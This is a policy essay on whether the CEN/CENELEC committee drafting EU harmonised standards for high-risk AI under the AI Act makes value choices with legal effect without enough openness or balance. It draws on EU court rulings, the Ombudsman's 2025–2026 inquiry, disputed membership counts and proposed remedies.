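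In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) added that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about interpretation. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the organisation behind the complaint to the Ombudsman, sent the Commission a commissioned legal paper arguing that the rule-of-law principles in the EU treaties apply to the drafting process itself.

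Put together, the argument runs:

1. Standards for high-risk AI settle value choices, such as how much uncertainty job applicants must bear.
2. A standard has legal effect once the Commission cites it.
3. Bodies that settle value choices with legal effect should work openly, represent the interests at stake in a balanced way and answer to the public.
4. CEN and CENELEC do not meet these conditions.
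5. They should therefore change how they work or leave the value choices to somebody else.

### Value choices inside technical clauses

Some value choices look like statistical ones. A robustness test of the hiring tool can use the measured rate, which leaves applicants to bear the uncertainty, or the lower bound of the confidence interval, which shifts it to the provider. Mathematics can't settle who should bear it or which fairness measure to use.

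The European Ombudsman made a similar point in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025. Because the Commission had asked for standards that help minimise risks to fundamental rights, the drafters would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

One objection to the legitimacy argument is that product standards have always involved such choices. A limit on a chemical in toys balances children's health against the cost of cleaner materials, and few people want a parliament to vote on it. But toxicologists and toy makers agree on what counts as harm, whereas an employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about whether the applicant was treated unjustly. This is a difference of degree, so the argument may well apply to some older standards too, but that is no reason to reject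 it for AI.

Another fair objection is that JTC 21 often declines to make value choices. Its risk management draft leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer and is less accountable to applicants than a committee is. But the Commission's checklist pushes the drafters towards precise wording. The more precisely a standard specifies what an auditor should check, the more value choices the committee has to make, so the objection to its legitimacy grows stronger as the standards improve.

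### What the Court decided, and what it left open

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the earlier case, James Elliott Construction sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, after pyrite in the supplier's crushed rock swelled and cracked a youth centre the company had built in Dublin. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such materials, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written.

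In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. Such a standard forms part of EU law because it implements EU legislation and the Commission initiates, manages and monitors its development. The Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". But the Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind Irish judges deciding a contract dispute between two companies.

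The judgment established who may interpret a cited standard, but not whether a court could invalidate one because of its content. The Court also did not apply its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, which stopped a European authority from delegating wide discretionary powers to private bodies. It is therefore still unclear whether *Meroni* limits what JTC 21 may decide.

The later case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit organisation, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported, because people need to be able to see the rules that form part of EU law. The Court did not decide whether copyright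 protects such standards, although its Advocate General had argued that it should not.

The ruling has mattered for AI since October 2026, when the Commission cited EN 18286. Anyone living in the EU can now rely on the ruling when asking the Commission for the standard's text. They couldn't do so in the three months between the standard's adoption and its citation.

The two rulings support the premise about legal effect, even though harmonised standards are voluntary. A retail chain can decide whether to follow a standard, but job applicants have no say in which tests its hiring tool must pass. In the opening letter, the Ombudsman goes further and says that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. That is too strong for most AI systems, because providers can offer their own evidence, but a small company may not be able to afford to do so.

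#### Drafts and minutes

Neither case was about how a committee reaches its decisions. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited, and so is not part of EU law before then. Agendas, minutes and experts' contributions never become part of EU law, the Commission argued, so the ruling can't create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. It added that it had to refuse access to preparatory material because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

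The European Ombudsman read the judgment more narrowly. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

Her reading is better. A judgment on finished standards doesn't create a right to see minutes, but it doesn't rule out such a right on other grounds. In 2008, in a case brought by Sweden and the politician Maurizio Turco, the Court held that the Council of the EU must in principle disclose legal advice on draft legislation. Such advice, like minutes, isn't law. The comparison is imperfect because harmonised standards are not legislation, but a document can clearly matter to the public without having legal effect.

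An applicant who reads the final standard can learn that it uses the measured rate, but would need the drafts and minutes to learn that somebody proposed the lower bound and why the committee rejected it.

EU rules on public access also present a practical obstacle, because they cover only documents that an institution holds. In August 2025 the Commission's digital department told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials from the Commission's AI Office can open the committee's folders on the standards bodies' online platform, where the committee posts its minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to review its answer, so it remains untested whether this access counts as holding the minutes.

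### Is it enough to check the result?

A defender of the system can accept that standards settle value choices with legal effect and still deny that the committee itself has to be open and balanced. On this view, public authorities make the result legitimate by controlling what goes into the process and what comes out.

The European Commission points to its standardisation request, the public enquiry, its own assessment before citation and the possibility of formal objections. Seven Commission officials also observe the drafting, and CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months on matters including how well they have involved small firms and societal groups.

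Both the enquiry and the Commission's reviews can change a standard. The enquiry forced a revision of EN 18286, although later standards could skip that step under the shortened procedure of October 2025. The Commission's reviews led to the rewriting of the cybersecurity draft.

But these checks help officials reject a standard that falls below the law more than they help them choose between several that satisfy it. The Commission accepts that it has no power to interfere with the technical content once a draft meets the legal requirements and follows the proper procedure. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness, and a rule based on either the measured rate or the lower bound could probably satisfy that. Officials could reject a draft with no decision rule, but they would struggle to reject a draft that used one of these rules because they preferred the other.

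Formal objections have the same limit. The Parliament can argue that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, but it can't object simply because it would prefer stronger protection for applicants. The Commission then decides on the objection, even though it chose to cite the standard.

The Commission may influence these choices more than its formal powers suggest, because the drafters need its approval. If an official persuades the committee to use the lower bound, a public authority has at least taken part in the decision. But the discussion is private, so nobody outside it can hold the official to account.

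Checking the result therefore makes the system more accountable, but it doesn't replace openness and balance when the committee chooses between lawful options, and many value choices are between such options.

### Who sits on the committee?

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members, according to Euronews (2025). Of the 143 members it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. These four American companies therefore had at least 13 members, about as many as all of civil society.

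JTC 21's inclusiveness task group started its own survey two months later. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's task group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | Questionnaire from 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Researchers identified members and their affiliations | Experts answered questions about themselves |
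| Number of people | 143 | Not stated in the Commission's reply |
| Treatment of consultants | Grouped with companies | Some may count as "independents" |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from outside industry |

The two results look contradictory, but both could be accurate.

The count depends heavily on how consultants are classified. A self-employed consultant who advises AI companies might tick "independent" in a questionnaire, while a campaign group would count the same person on the corporate side. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' count had described themselves as independent, companies would make up only 38% of the 143 people. Consultants, academics and civil society members would make up 42%, and the non-corporate side would have a majority if at least 12 of the remaining 29 people came from public authorities or were independent.

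Whether a consultant should be labelled "company" or "independent" depends on who pays them, and the published figures don't show that.

The counts may also cover different people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 300. If there were 200, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57 of them. Depending on where those 57 worked, the true share from companies and consultancies could have been between 39% and 68%.

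Answers to a voluntary questionnaire can also mislead if some groups reply at higher rates than others. In a hypothetical committee of 200, 110 experts come from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others reply, the survey receives 44 answers from industry and 54 from the rest. The others then make up 55% of the respondents but only 45% of the committee. The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate, so it is impossible to tell whether something like this happened.

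The Commission's position has shifted. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Its later reply relied on the survey instead, without explaining the difference. The membership could have changed in the meantime, but the different categories seem a more likely explanation.

The evidence establishes neither a corporate majority nor a balanced committee. Outsiders can't settle the question because the platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and that list is not public. The survey's detailed results are on the same platform.

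#### Numbers and influence

Even an agreed count of experts would be a poor measure of influence. Experts draft the text, but national standards bodies vote on it, and under a 2022 amendment to EU law only those bodies can decide to adopt a requested standard. A company with four experts on the committee therefore has no vote of its own, but it can help shape the text and possibly the positions of the national bodies it belongs to.

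Consensus also gives small groups some protection. The usual rule in standardisation is that drafters try to resolve sustained opposition from any important interest, so one determined consumer expert can have more influence than civil society's share of the membership suggests. But that expert has to take part in the discussions. The 2025 count included about 13 civil society members, and the JRC had counted 37 activities in the programme the year before, almost three per member. A large technology company can send different specialists to different projects.

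The Commission defends a strong role for industry on the grounds that standards need technical knowledge and companies are their main users. This argument is hard to dismiss because JTC 21 is short of experts, and a committee without people who build AI systems would probably write worse tests and take even longer. But the need for engineers doesn't give them authority over questions outside engineering. Being able to calculate how many CVs a reliable test needs doesn't give an engineer a better claim than an applicant to decide who should bear the remaining uncertainty.

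### The groups that represent everyone else

EU law gives a formal role in standardisation to organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. According to the European Commission, one organisation of each kind follows JTC 21's work. The table shows their average annual EU grants for all standardisation work, of which AI is only a small part.

| Organisation | Represents | Average grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
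|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

Some of these roles are substantial. Other organisations take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. In its January 2025 response, the Commission said the number of civil society experts was clearly higher than for other safety rules.

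The grants add up to about €4.2 million a year. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, that pays for 42 people to cover everything from toys to machinery. ETUC's share would pay for fewer than four. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but that long procedures, expense and a lack of skills still hinder them. Funding the work an organisation already does does not necessarily enable it to do as much as a large company.

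SBS's position also shows that groups outside big business are not necessarily the people affected by AI. A small company that sells hiring software may want cheap tests, while the applicants it screens want thorough ones. Adding either group counts as making a committee more inclusive, but adding the company doesn't give the applicants representation.

### From complaint to decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. In particular, it asked the Commission to:

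- publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups
- improve the balance of societal interests

The Ombudsman opened her inquiry on 26 September with thirteen questions. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. One of her concerns was the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how. She found this hard to reconcile with the Court's requirement of detailed monitoring.

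The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It called the quotation incomplete because it had also mentioned its power to review finished standards. It confirmed that it was responsible for both monitoring the process and assessing the result, accepting responsibility more clearly than in its earlier answer. It also listed reforms it had made after the *James Elliott* judgment, such as a new template for requests and a handbook on standardisation, although the edition of the handbook it cites dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

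The Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups, arguing that their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude companies that provide AI systems. It also wanted an assessment of how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model, which relies partly on selling standards.

The argument about conflicts of interest is weak. The Commission's rules require people appointed to an expert group as independent individuals to be free of conflicts, but they also let organisations join to represent an interest openly. JTC 21 could let companies do the same. Corporate Europe Observatory was asking consultants to name their clients, which they can do without leaving the committee.

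In April the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusion, but she still had important questions about transparency. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from CEN and CENELEC, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

The European Ombudsman made her decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. She found no maladministration, the term for an EU institution's failure to follow the law or the principles of good administration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

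The Ombudsman asked the Commission to "use the means at its disposal to encourage" the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent. She made a series of suggestions on how to do this, but the published summary of the case does not list them. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and even if the Commission followed them, it would only be encouraging CEN and CENELEC.

The decision strengthens the Commission's case on accountability, especially since the Ombudsman's office could inspect documents that outsiders can't see. But it doesn't refute the legitimacy argument. The Ombudsman examined whether the Commission was doing its job properly within the existing system, which the Commission could do even if that system assigns some decisions to the wrong people.

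### Remedies

The complainant's proposals would open up the existing committee. Others would move the value choices to a public authority.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish experts' employers and clients | Outsiders could see whose interests are represented | Experts' personal data, and clients who want secrecy |
| Publish minutes and working drafts | Outsiders could see which options the committee rejected | Loss of sales, and experts who speak less freely |
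| Fund more societal experts | Affected groups could attend more of the work | Few people know both AI testing and fundamental rights |
| Have the Commission write common specifications | A public authority would choose | The Commission needs the same scarce experts |
| Put the value choice in the law or the standardisation request | Drafters would start from a public decision | Officials have to identify the choice in advance |

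Publishing affiliations would be the easiest change to make. The Commission cited personal data as a reason for keeping the list of participants private, but JTC 21 could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone. For consultants, it could add the sector of their main clients. This would replace two incompatible headcounts with one that anybody could check, though it wouldn't make the committee balanced.

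Minutes are harder to publish. The standards bodies' code of conduct protects experts from having their remarks attributed to them, which may make an engineer more willing to admit a weakness in an employer's product. Working drafts also contain much of the text that CEN and CENELEC later sell. Neither reason justifies keeping everything confidential. Without attributing remarks or releasing the draft, JTC 21 could publish a short note on each major value choice, giving the options it considered and its reasons. For the robustness test, JTC 21 could explain in one page why it chose the measured rate or the lower bound.

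JTC 21 does more than most committees to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied. The Commission advises people who want to see more to join through their national standards body. Joining helps an expert with time to attend, but not a journalist who wants to report on the working documents, because participants are not allowed to pass them on.

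More money would help the societal groups, but finding and training the experts would take time. Even a perfectly balanced committee would be unelected, so trade unions, banks and consumer groups could agree on a compromise that voters would reject.

Common specifications would let the Commission decide, but writing whole specifications just to settle a few value choices seems excessive. The Commission could instead state those choices in the standardisation request and leave the technical detail to JTC 21. For instance, a request might specify that uncertainty in a test must count against the provider, and the drafters would then work out the sample sizes and calculations. National governments vote on these requests through a committee, so the choice would have some democratic backing, and an applicant could find out who had made it.

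The Commission may soon have a chance to try this, because M/613 expires in February 2027, probably before the standards on accuracy and robustness are finished. A new or extended request could also require CEN and CENELEC to publish affiliations and reasons. The two organisations can refuse a request, so pushing too hard is risky. But they receive EU funding and need the Commission to cite their standards, which gives the Commission considerable bargaining power.

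This approach works only for choices that somebody has noticed. When the Commission wrote its request in 2025, it could hardly have foreseen every value choice involved in setting a sample size or defining "unwanted" bias. Drafters will keep finding such choices while they work, and amending a request is slow. The Commission took two years to replace M/593 with M/613. The published notes would matter most for these choices, because they would let the Commission, the Parliament and the people affected learn of a choice while there was still time to object.
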